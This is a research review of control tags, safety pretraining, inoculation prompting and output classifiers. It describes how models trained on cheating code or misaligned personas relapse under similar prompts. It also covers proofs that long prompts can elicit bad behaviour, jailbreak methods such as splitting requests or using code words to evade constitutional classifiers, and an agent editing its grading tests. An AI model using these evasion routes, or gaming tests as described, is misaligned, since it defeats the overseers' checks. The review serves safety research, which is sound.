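*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) conflicts more directly with the 30% result. In its experiments, models learned to write reflections on safety, either in post-training alone or in pretraining as well. Both versions stayed robust after harmless fine-tuning. They differed only after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, which quickly erased the reflections learned in post-training alone. The results may conflict because a written reflection gives a model more to learn from than a single token does. The experiments also used different models and training recipes, and any of these differences might matter more.

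Behaviour learned early can fade too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports on models that learned a set of values from the first token of pretraining. After further training on chemistry texts, they still did better than other models on tests of those values, but all the models became easier to jailbreak. Mixing 5% safety data into the chemistry texts restored both the test scores and the resistance to jailbreaks. A developer could try the same with tagged text whenever a model is trained further. The mathematics round in *Safety Pretraining* included no safety data, so it was a harder test than a careful developer would need to pass.

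### Tokens learned on a frozen model

Another way to protect a control from later training is to leave the model unchanged and train only the control. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two finished Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its control tokens are lists of numbers that software places before the user's request. They don't label any training text, and the model never predicts them. Each set of tokens switches on one rule, such as refusing requests about gambling when the user is a child.

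The training data covered addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, with 500 requests for each, plus 500 unrelated ones. For a forbidden request, the tokens learned to bring out a fixed refusal. For a request $x$ that the active rules allow, the training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\text{ctrl}}(\cdot \mid z, x)\big)$$

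where $z$ is the active tokens. The first term rewards a good answer, and the second penalises any difference from what the model would have written without the tokens. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1.

With five tokens per category, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 99.8% of forbidden requests and wrongly refused 4.3% of other requests. With four categories active at once, these rates were 100.0% and 1.8%. The success rate of written instructions fell from 76.7% with one category to 44.5% with four. The tokens had almost no effect on MMLU scores, and the researchers could add new categories later without retraining the old ones.

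The sets of tokens had to be trained in combination. When Peng and colleagues trained each set separately and then switched on several together, refusals fell to about half with two categories and a third with three, as if one set were overriding the others. Developers combining many control tags should test the combinations as well as each tag alone.

These results don't contradict the weak result for late tags in *Safety Pretraining*, because the tests were different. Peng and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model afterwards or try to jailbreak it. Their tokens fit one exact set of weights, so fine-tuning the model might well break them, although training new ones would take little compute. The method also needs software that can identify in advance which rule applies, and it gives no warning when the model is about to slip into an untrustworthy mode.

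### Does safety pretraining cost ability?

Maini and colleagues report no loss of ability. On nine standard benchmarks, their model trained on raw data averaged 42.8% and their model trained with all the data changes averaged 42.9%, but they did not include the tagged model in this comparison. They found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, though their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness.

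Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested the released SafeLM and reached a different conclusion about ability. They gave identical safety post-training to SafeLM and SmolLM2, a standard model with the same design, and then fine-tuned both on the same school mathematics. SafeLM kept most of its safety, which confirms the central finding. But it averaged 27.4% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, which they describe as substantially below SmolLM2's average.

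Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a raw-data model they trained in the same way, while Sam and colleagues compared their model with SmolLM2. SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, far more than the 600 billion that Sam and colleagues used with the safety recipe, and much of the gap with SmolLM2 probably comes from this difference. The first comparison is therefore the better measure of how much the data changes reduce performance, and the second is more useful to someone choosing between the two finished models.

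The choice of baseline may affect the safety results too. In *Safety Pretraining*, fine-tuning on harmless data nearly quadrupled the standard model's attack success rate, to 38.8%. In the later test, SmolLM2's rate rose by 11.6 percentage points. A model with more training may lose less of its safety, and safety pretraining would then help it less. Neither paper tests this on a model the size of a commercial assistant.

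Shang and colleagues also found that SafeLM can be used with less compute as a teacher for models that are already more capable. The student writes replies, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards SafeLM's. A student with 1.7 billion parameters then averaged 48.2% on the three ability tests, and its attack success rate rose by only 5 points after further training on mathematics. The method also made Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters safer. However, the training used SafeLM's rewritten text, refusals and moral education, with no mention of the tag. A developer who also wanted the student to give warnings would probably have to teach it the tag separately.

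## Does a label stop bad habits and false claims from spreading?

A label can stop most of a bad habit from spreading, but the habit often returns when a prompt resembles the label. False claims seem to spread more easily than bad habits. Masking a control tag is only useful if the model uses what it learned from tagged text only when the tag is present. Nothing guarantees this, because the same weights produce tagged and untagged text.

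### Web addresses as source labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, researchers put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. They trained the model to predict the text but not the domain name, because training on both slightly lowered performance. The model could therefore respond to a label but never learned to produce one as a warning.

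The final, label-free phase was necessary. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the prompt had no address, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining. Adding the label-free phase raised the average to 56.7%, and an ordinary model needed 50% more data to match it.

So part of the model's ability had come to depend on a label, and a fairly short training phase without labels removed that dependence. The researchers wanted this, but it's a bad sign for a safety tag, because later training on untagged text might make a bad habit appear without its tag in the same way. They didn't study post-training, so this is a guess.

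In the toxicity test, the average score with Wikipedia's address was several times lower than for an ordinary model with no address. The address also made the ordinary model less toxic, though by a smaller amount. This is good evidence that a source label can make a model's output less toxic, but weaker evidence that the model keeps rude text to the addresses of rude sites, since the test only used a clean site's address.

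Replacing each address with a random string improved ability just as much. The label apparently has to show which documents belong together, but it doesn't have to mean anything in advance. That suits control tags, which usually start as meaningless tokens.

### Learning which source to trust

A label for unreliable text should also make the model believe the text less. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can produce this effect. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions and questions. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. The answer to a matching question about what xyz did is "Queen".

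One tag always came before definitions that agreed with the answers, and another always came before definitions that contradicted them. A contradictory definition might identify "abc" as Socrates, for example, while the answers put abc in the United Kingdom. Both tags were random strings, so the model could only learn from the data which tag marked reliable definitions.

In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about these aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from new text. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

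The tag also had to predict whether a definition was true. Let $\alpha$ be the share of definitions with the reliable tag that were true, which was also the share with the unreliable tag that were false. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the tag carried no information and had no effect. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A labeller that is right 95% of the time could therefore make its remaining mistakes more harmful, because the model has learned to rely on its labels.

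Even when the tag was perfectly accurate, the model absorbed some of the false definitions, although this could only hurt it on the training questions. It did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that seeing two names side by side is enough for the model to associate them.

The researchers also found a result they couldn't explain. When they asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on new definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. These results all come from toy data, so it's hard to say how strongly a model would learn to distrust a real source.

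### False claims behind a tag

Later work with a larger model and more realistic documents is less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Every synthetic document began with the same tag, which the model wasn't trained to predict.

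Without the tag, the model was less likely to bring up the claim in answers to distantly related questions, but it still treated the claim as true when the subject came up. Models trained this way used such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them in a debate with another model. They tended to abandon only the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, when challenged.

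The tag in this experiment didn't indicate that the documents were false, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data contradicted them. A tag that regularly appeared with false claims might work better, as it did with the aliases. But the model's belief didn't seem to depend on how credible the documents were. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, and this didn't change how strongly the model believed the claim.

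*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also tried to tie belief to a label on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, and each document began with a label, a tag containing the false fact it was about. They wanted the model to believe any new false fact that a developer put in the same place in the prompt. In some tests, this worked nearly as well as training the model on each fact separately, but in others it fell short. Belief kept rising as the researchers added more training facts.

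A label that states the fact helps the model predict the document a great deal, while a constant tag adds little after the first few sentences. Training therefore does less to make what the model learns depend on a constant tag.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The best-studied kind of label for bad habits is an instruction. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour, with an added instruction that asks for that behaviour. They leave out the instruction when they use the model, hoping it has learned to behave badly only when asked.

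A paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, from researchers who developed the method independently, gives a simple example. All the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the instruction during training is "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but keeps answering in English. The instruction accounts for the Spanish, so the model doesn't adopt it as a habit.

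*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on cheating in programming tasks. Each task included one test that the program had to pass, and every training answer passed it by hard-coding the expected result. For example, one task was to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, with a test that expects 2 for the number 10. The training answer was a function that always returns 2. The inoculated version of the data included an instruction to write code that passes only the given test.

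They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a base model, five times for each condition. A solution counted as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. Every training example was a cheat, but with two of the four inoculation instructions the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions without learning to cheat by default. All four instructions also worked better than training on the plain data and then asking for a general solution. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, did much worse, so changing the prompt after training wasn't enough on its own.

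Wichers and colleagues offer a rough theory of why this works. Let $T(M, C)$ be how often model $M$ shows a habit in context $C$. The context $C_s$ contains the instruction and $C_0$ doesn't. Training with the instruction turns the original model $M_0$ into $M_s$, and

$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\big[T(M_s, C_s) - T(M_0, C_s)\big]$$

The right side is the change in behaviour with the instruction, multiplied by the fraction $k$ that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time by default, training raises cheating with the instruction to 100%, and $k$ is one half. If the original model already cheated 80% of the time with the instruction, training raises that rate by 20 points, and 10 of these carry over. The model then cheats 15% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction had no effect on the original model, the rate with the instruction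 rises from 5% to 100%, or 95 points, and the model ends up cheating about 52% of the time without it.

The theory fits most of the tests. In four comparisons, instructions that produced the bad behaviour more strongly beforehand tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The Qwen experiment is a weaker fit, because none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet some still worked very well. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction and to cheat in the same training run.

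The theory is less encouraging for a control tag. A new token produces no bad behaviour before training, so the model has to learn all of it with the tag present. Containment then depends entirely on a low $k$. But a low $k$ for everything in the training data would also confine the model's good habits to tagged text. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found this problem with fixed instructions, which weakened the good trait when the instruction was absent. Rephrasing the instruction during training restored the good trait but also brought back some of the bad one.

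Other results suggest the method is fragile. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Preliminary runs also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request. In *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, simple instructions failed on a dataset of realistic cheating, and the only instruction that worked drew heavily on the prompt that had generated the dataset.

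### The habit comes back under similar prompts

Most of these tests checked the model with an ordinary prompt or with the instruction itself. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in between. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When they used that format to ask the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

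They then trained ten models with an inoculation instruction about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. The inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of the later tests. When tested with the instruction, the other nine claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time, far more often than models trained without it.

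A label that selects a mode reliably should have this effect, and software could block the exact instruction. But other prompts also triggered the Hitler persona. Asking the model to be funny when role-playing brought it back in up to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. Telling the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back at substantial rates. With a different inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very similar wording triggered the persona, so the choice of label matters a lot.

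Misalignment spread less when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. The model learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6%, and milder or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. The same change did little for Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues note that training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used inoculation.

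Similar wording should be less of a problem for a control tag, because the tag is a single token that ordinary text doesn't contain. But the model can still associate the bad habit with other features of the tagged text, such as its subject or format.

### Should developers label everything?

A 2026 proposal would extend inoculation to all of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers would put a statement of context before every training text, for example telling the model that it is a helpful AI and that the following document is of unknown quality. The statement would end with a special separator that only the company running the model could insert, which should make it harder to forge. The proposal includes no experiments, and its proposer concedes that a model might simply memorise a statement that never varies.

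At almost the same time, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues published experiments on that weakness in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. They trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on answers that mixed a good trait with a bad one, such as French written in capitals, or historical background followed by dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each of five settings, 95% of the data had both traits and 5% had only the good one.

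Putting the same instruction before every answer caused the bad trait to appear under prompts that didn't ask for it and weakened the good trait under ordinary prompts. The training data never showed the model that the good trait should appear without the instruction, or that the bad one shouldn't.

Their alternative gives the instruction only to answers that have or might have the bad trait. The safe answers get a variety of other prompts, including ordinary ones, unrelated statements and instructions that forbid the bad trait. Of the 5,000 training positions, 3,750 went to the mixed answers and 1,250 to 250 safe answers, repeated about five times each. Averaged over the five settings, this reduced leakage to the level of a model trained only on safe answers. It also preserved more of the good trait. Repeating the safe answers helped reduce leakage, but only a larger variety of safe answers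 reliably strengthened the good trait.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also added labelling errors on purpose. Adding the instruction to safe answers did little harm. Leaving it off answers with the bad trait quickly brought back both the habit and the leakage, even though this mistake affected only a third as many training positions as the first at the same error rate. A labeller who is unsure should therefore apply the tag.

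In one of their extensions, which is very close to a control tag, they added a password to the instruction for answers with the bad trait and gave many safe answers a wrong password or none. The correct password then brought out the bad trait far more strongly than any variant without it. A reserved token from Llama's vocabulary worked about as well as a rare word, and software could remove such a token from anything a user types. In some settings, the password brought out part of the bad trait even without the instruction. That is a flaw in a password meant to work only with an instruction, but not in a control tag, which is supposed to select its mode by itself.

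The person who proposed labelling everything sees little conflict between the two ideas, since labels describing each text's source and quality would also vary from text to text. That seems right, because the experiments are evidence against giving every text the same label and for giving good and bad text different labels. But the experiments cover only fine-tuning on pairs of traits that are easy to separate, and neither side has tested its idea in pretraining.

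### When containment should fail

Containment should be weakest where bad text is common. Suppose a share $b$ of the text in some setting is bad and the labeller misses a fraction $m$ of it. If the labeller never tags good text by mistake, the share of bad text among the untagged text in that setting is

$$\frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)}$$

With a labeller that misses one bad text in ten, this gives:

| Bad text in the setting | Bad text among what remains untagged |
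|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

The same labeller works very well in the first row and is nearly useless in the last. A model that learns these frequencies will misbehave in the last setting even when software masks the tag. Speeches by powerful AIs in fiction may be a setting like this, because so many of the speakers are hostile. If every example in a setting is bad, even perfect labels give the model no example of good behaviour there, so it has to generalise from other settings.

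A tag also fails if it comes before every training text. It then carries no information about which texts are bad, so next-word prediction doesn't teach the model to make its behavior depend on the tag. A safety tag in pretraining is less likely to have this problem, because most of the training text would be good and would not be tagged.

The third danger is that the content predicts the behaviour at least as well as the label does. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. There was no tag, but the subject of fish worked like one. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

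A developer who had tagged every poisoned recipe would have had the same problem, because the tag and the fish would always have appeared together. The model could have learned to rely on either, so it might still have poisoned fish recipes when the tag was masked. The developer could fix this by adding safe fish recipes without the tag, so that only the tag predicts the poison. If the tagged text quotes an unaligned AI, the developer could add untagged passages in which an AI discusses the same dangerous subjects and behaves well.

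Another remedy is to put the bad habit in a removable part of the network. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* replaces the instruction with an adapter during training, which developers remove before they use the model. Across nine set-ups, this left fewer surprising triggers than instructions did, although the size of the overall improvement is uncertain. However, without the adapter, the model has no label to produce when it is about to misbehave.

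## Can a jailbreak produce bad text without the label?

A jailbreak can, in principle, produce bad text without the label. Software can catch bad text that carries a control tag, so an attacker needs bad text without one. A model trained with an imperfect labeller has learned to write some, because the labeller left some of the bad text in the training data untagged. How easily a prompt can elicit such text depends on which mistakes the labeller made.

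### Why a long enough prompt works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that keeps some probability. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. The mixture is like the earlier blend of Reddit and Wikipedia, with bad and good conduct in place of the two sources. A function $B$ scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and $B_P(s)$ is the average score of the next sentence after a prompt $s$.

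The theorem also assumes that the bad component stays bad, so its average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. And it assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. If the bad component writes a text $s$ and then a further sentence $s'$, then on average

$$\log \frac{P_-(s' \mid s)}{P_+(s' \mid s)} > \beta$$

for some positive $\beta$, however long $s$ is. Each new sentence in the bad style is therefore further evidence that the text comes from the bad component.

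The proof has four steps:

1. Let the bad component write $n$ sentences. Each adds more than $\beta$ to the log ratio on average, so the total is above $n\beta$ on average.
2. At least one actual sequence must reach that average. Use it as the prompt $s$, which gives $P_-(s)/P_+(s) > e^{n\beta}$.
3. By Bayes' rule, the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by that ratio. The model's behaviour then approaches that of the bad component:

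$$|B_P(s) - B_{P_-}(s)| \le 2\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)} < \frac{2}{\alpha}\,e^{-n\beta}$$

4. To bring the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, choose $n$ large enough to make the right side smaller than $\varepsilon$. This many sentences will do:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm. Making the bad component a million times rarer therefore adds only $13.8/\beta$ sentences to the prompt.

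Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 18 to 30 and $\beta$ is 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama 2 models. Even with the values least favourable to an attacker and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about seven sentences, although $\alpha$ is then about one in ten trillion.

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a 13-billion-parameter chat model to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original started to behave like the copy after about three sentences. An instruction to behave well, placed before the prompt, delayed this by about one sentence. In a base model with no safety training, $\beta$, which measures how easily bad behaviour can be distinguished from good, was about a fifth of its value in the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would shorten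 the prompt an attacker needs.

### Where the assumptions may fail

In *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, Dearnaley cites the theorem as proof that a suitable prompt can always defeat post-training, but he leaves out its assumptions. A network gives every possible sentence some probability, but that alone doesn't mean it has a component that stays bad after every prompt. A rude character who always apologises after three sentences would break the assumption about $\gamma$. Two characters who write more and more alike would break the assumption about $\beta$, although Wolf and colleagues show that the result can still hold if the evidence per sentence shrinks gradually.

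The theorem covers only the next sentence, and a harmful plan takes many sentences. The theorem could be applied to whole paragraphs instead, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would then have different values. The proof also builds its prompt from the bad component. An attacker can't isolate that component, but the disagreeable copy worked well as a substitute.

The theorem's most important limit for tags is that it describes a model with fixed weights and no software checking its output. Wolf and colleagues do consider one such check, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the best-behaved. To overcome it, an attacker's prompt needs only $(\log n)/\beta$ more sentences, or about half a sentence for 16 replies and $\beta = 5$. Resampling when a tag appears should help even less, because the tag is only an estimate of how bad the text is. Stopping and raising an alarm works differently, by limiting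 how often an attacker can try.

### A prompt that multiplies bad text

Suppose 2% of the training text is bad and the labeller catches 95% of it. Labelled bad text is then 1.9% of the training text, and unlabelled bad text is 0.1%. The toy model used earlier to compare masking and stopping had the same proportions, and the two policies barely differed there in ordinary use.

If $\beta$ is 5, a jailbreak would need less than two sentences to multiply the weight of all bad text by 1,000. For every 98 parts of good text, there would then be 1,900 parts of labelled bad text and 100 parts of unlabelled bad text, or 2,098 parts in total.

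With masking, the labelled part disappears and the model chooses from the rest:

$$\frac{100}{98 + 100} = 50.5\%$$

With stopping, the labelled part still takes up its share of the runs, but those runs end:

$$\text{ended: } \frac{1900}{2098} = 90.6\% \qquad \text{bad text: } \frac{100}{2098} = 4.8\%$$

Stopping at the tag makes each bad reply harder to get. The attacker needs about 21 attempts on average instead of two, and about 19 of them trigger the tag. About half of the replies that get through are still bad, as they were without stopping. If the developer suspended accounts at the first tag, an attacker would get bad text before the suspension only 5% of the time. However, ordinary use also triggers the tag in 1.9% of runs, so a real policy would have to allow several tags before suspending an account.

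In general, let $b$ be the share of bad text, $m$ the fraction the labeller misses and $K$ the multiplier. The share of runs that give bad text is

$$\text{masking: } \frac{Kbm}{1-b+Kbm} \qquad\qquad \text{stopping: } \frac{Kbm}{1-b+Kb}$$

As $K$ grows, the share with masking approaches 100%, while the share with stopping never exceeds $m$, here 5%.

This ceiling disappears if the prompt favours unlabelled bad text in particular. Multiply only that part by 1,000, and there are 98 parts of good text, 1.9 of labelled bad text and 100 of unlabelled bad text. Stopping then ends about 1% of runs, and bad text appears in

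$$\frac{100}{98 + 1.9 + 100} = 50.0\%$$

| Effect of the prompt | Policy | Runs ended | Runs that give bad text |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Masking | 0% | 0.1% |
| None | Stopping | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| All bad text × 1,000 | Masking | 0% | 50.5% |
| All bad text × 1,000 | Stopping | 90.6% | 4.8% |
| Only unlabelled bad text × 1,000 | Masking | 0% | 50.5% |
| Only unlabelled bad text × 1,000 | Stopping | 1.0% | 50.0% |

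### Which labelling mistakes can a prompt exploit?

A prompt can favour unlabelled bad text only if that text differs in some way from labelled bad text. If the labeller misses one insult in twenty at random, the missed insults look like all the others. A prompt that makes insults more likely then raises labelled and unlabelled insults in the same proportion, so stopping generation at the label still lets through only about one in twenty.

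Real labellers make systematic mistakes. One might catch every crude insult but miss the sarcastic ones. The model then learns to write sarcastic insults without a tag, and a sarcastic prompt brings them out. In the theorem's terms, unlabelled bad text is now a separate component, with a weight of 0.1%, that is clearly distinguishable from everything else.

It is also dangerous for the labeller to miss whole documents. Suppose 5% of bad documents have no tags, and the rest have a tag on every bad passage. Untagged bad passages then appear only in the documents the labeller missed, so a well-trained model given one in its prompt should expect the following passages to lack tags too. A user could cause this by pasting in some bad text. If the labeller's mistakes fall on random passages instead, a missing tag on one passage doesn't make a missing tag on the next more likely.

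The overall miss rate still matters. This table again uses a prompt that multiplies bad text by 1,000:

| Share of bad text the labeller misses | Bad runs with masking | Bad runs with stopping, all bad text multiplied | Bad runs with stopping, only unlabelled bad text multiplied |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 80.1% |
| 5% | 50.5% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 16.9% | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

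A stronger prompt can overcome even a labeller that misses only 0.1%, despite its excellent result here. If a prompt multiplies the unlabelled bad text by a million, bad text appears in about 95% of runs with either policy. At $\beta = 5$, the extra factor of 1,000 takes about 1.4 more sentences. If a prompt can find the kind of bad text the labeller misses, reducing the labeller's mistakes delays the jailbreak but doesn't prevent it.

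### When no tag is due

The argument so far assumes that the model reproduces the labeller's decisions perfectly. A real model is an imperfect classifier of its own output, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail. In a footnote to *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, Dearnaley points out that researchers understand fairly well how to harden image classifiers, but that text classifiers are more difficult to harden. It is hard to measure how close two sentences are in meaning, whereas a small change to an image is easy to define.

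The attacks on Korbak and colleagues' models and on the red flag models support the worry that a jailbreak can produce bad text without the label. A separate control channel like Castillo and colleagues' wouldn't remove this risk, because a warning tag has to depend on the user's text.

A model could also reach a bad decision without leaving its trusted mode. Dearnaley asks what would stop a model from shifting into a worse mode as it reasons step by step. Wolf and colleagues show that in a conversation, each well-behaved reply becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. But reasoning that drifts towards a bad plan also stays in the context and makes the next bad step more likely.

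The tag may still appear if the drift ends in a recognisable bad mode, but it probably won't if the drift ends in the specious moral arguments that Dearnaley worries about. He suggests two signs of this problem: moral mistakes that consistently lean in one direction, and more mistakes than a model of that ability should make. He considers both hard to test. Even a good test would work only over many runs and couldn't stop any particular one.

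Labellers have similar trouble with a con artist who is charming for three pages before stealing anything. Dearnaley answers that well-labelled text would include the charming pages in the deceit tags. That works only if the labeller reads ahead to the theft. If it scores each sentence alone, it leaves those pages untagged, and the model learns that a trusted speaker sometimes turns deceitful.

The labeller does worst on new kinds of misconduct. If nobody thought of a category for an agent that quietly edits the tests used to grade it, the labeller misses all such text, and stopping at the tag gives no protection, even without a jailbreak. A tag for a kind of speaker, such as a quoted unaligned AI, could cover some unforeseen acts, but only if the model performs them while playing that speaker.

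### Warnings and better labels

The tag probability gives an early warning of a broad attack. In the example, it jumps from 1.9% to 90.6%. In the selective attack, it falls to about 1% because most of the probability has moved to unlabelled bad text, so the model would look safer than usual to the developer.

Fixing this requires better labels. Dearnaley suggests using a classifier that needs little compute to catch nearly everything suspicious, then one that needs more compute to remove the false alarms. He also suggests training a second model, which would never be deployed, to generate text that fools the labeller, so that developers can find and correct the labeller's blind spots. This seems more useful against jailbreaks, since it targets systematic labelling mistakes directly.

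Developers can also tag doubtful text. Anthropic sets a similar "safety margin" for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking, so they block some harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones. Suppose a labeller with such a margin misses 1% of bad text instead of 5%, but also tags 2% of good text. Under the broad attack, stopping would let bad text through in 1% of runs instead of 4.8%. In ordinary use, it would end 3.9% of runs instead of 1.9%, and about half of the runs it ended would be harmless.

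### A separate classifier on the output

Dearnaley also proposes running the labelling classifiers on the finished model's output. This would catch bad text that the classifiers can detect but the model failed to tag. It would do little about bad text that the classifiers miss, because they would miss it again, so catching that text would require a check that makes different errors.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-tested example of a separate check. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Researchers generated training examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless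 requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could break a harmful request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces and have the model put it together, or have the model answer in code words. These tricks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such method and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

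The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that processes the output together with the input, because the input can show what the code words stand for. They then added a first stage to save computation. In the final system, a linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate language model. For that traffic, the system weights the probe's score and the model's score almost equally.

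People recruited to break each system tried to find one method that would answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk jailbreak was one that answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
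| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the last gain in robustness is less certain. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The bounty and the questions also changed between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

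*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced automated attack evaded the deployed classifier at least 92% of the time on each of three Claude models, and that the models lost little ability. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls the safety claims for such classifiers heuristic, meaning they rest on tests, not a mathematical guarantee. A separate classifier makes an attack much harder, but it has the same basic weakness as a tag.

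Developers can replace a separate classifier without retraining the main model, whereas fixing a pretrained tag could take a whole new training run. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, in over 99% of cases. That result is a poor guide to how well the classifier will block new attacks.

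### Do the two checks fail together?

In the broad attack, stopping on the tag left bad text in 4.8% of runs. Adding a classifier that misses 5% of bad text would reduce this to 0.24% if its mistakes were independent of the labeller's. If it missed exactly what the labeller missed, the figure would stay at 4.8%.

Between these extremes, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two miss rates and $\rho$ the correlation between the misses. The share of bad text that both miss is

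$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If the two checks each miss 5% of bad text and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 0.25% of it. With a correlation of only 0.3, both miss about 1.7%, and bad text gets through in about 1.6% of runs under the attack. An attacker who searched for text that both checks miss would raise these rates.

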